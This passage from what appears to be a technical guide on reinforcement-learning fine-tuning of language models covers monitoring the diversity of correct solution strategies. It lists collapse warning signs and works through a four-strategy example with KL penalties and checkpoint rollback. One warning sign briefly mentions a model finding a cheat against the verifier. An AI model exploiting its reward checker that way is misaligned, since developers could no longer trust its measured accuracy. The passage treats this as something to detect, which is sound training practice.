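**4. Correct mass and correct shares should be tracked separately.** Both should be measured on the same held-out prompts at least every half pass through the training data, because collapse can be fast. In the 7-billion-parameter MaxRL run on MathIR, pass@8 peaked at 36.5% after one and a half passes and was zero one pass later. PCMD is a convenient summary, but comparing the individual shares with those in the filtered samples is a better test of whether training preserved the reference proportions.

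**5. Stop or adjust when a warning sign appears.** The main ones are:

- PCMD falls, or the divergence between shares grows, while accuracy keeps rising.
- A strategy that was common in the filtered samples disappears from several hundred correct responses.
- Nearly every training group is all correct or all wrong, so the reward provides almost no signal.
- Repeated samples become identical word for word.
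- A solution that was rare in the filtered samples becomes common, which may mean that the model has found a cheat.
- Responses run to the length limit or lack a final answer. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the fraction of responses with a properly marked answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

The list of warning signs omits falling token entropy, which may only mean that the model is making fewer mistakes. After a warning, training should resume from the last good checkpoint with a stronger penalty or more replay.

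### The procedure on the four-strategy prompt

From a thousand reference samples, the developer would estimate a correct mass of about 0.40, split among four strategies in shares of about 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If the developer isn't sure that the verifier is sound and chooses to keep the reference proportions by strategy, those shares are the target.

If the developer needs 10,000 answers, filtering takes about 25,000 samples, and training isn't worth the trouble. If the developer needs ten million, training would save about 14.5 million samples. For a target accuracy of 95%, the formula for the KL penalty gives $\beta = 0.30$. Suppose that training drifts anyway and produces these checkpoints:

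| Measurement | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.33, 0.20, 0.095, 0.025 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.025, 0.005 |
| Correct mass | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Distance due to wrong answers (nats) | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Distance due to shares (nats) | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Total distance (nats) | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| PCMD | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Accuracy and total distance have both improved, but the distance due to shares has grown from almost nothing to 0.27 nats, and PCMD has fallen by more than a third, so the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint.

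The next run could replace the ordinary penalty with CoKL, using a coefficient of 1. CoKL's developers chose that value after also testing 0.1 and 10. In the softmax model, the reward still favors A, but the penalty pulls the shares back toward the target. At a correct mass of 0.95, the two effects balance when the shares are 51%, 30%, 15% and 4%. As accuracy rises further, the balanced shares move closer to the reference proportions.

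A final test could draw a thousand new samples from the trained policy. If 95% of them are correct, about 48 should use D if its share of correct solutions matches the 5% target, and about 38 if its share is 4%. The later checkpoint in the table would produce about five. Chance can move the count by about 13 either way, so this test would easily detect the collapse but could not reliably distinguish a 4% share from a 5% one.
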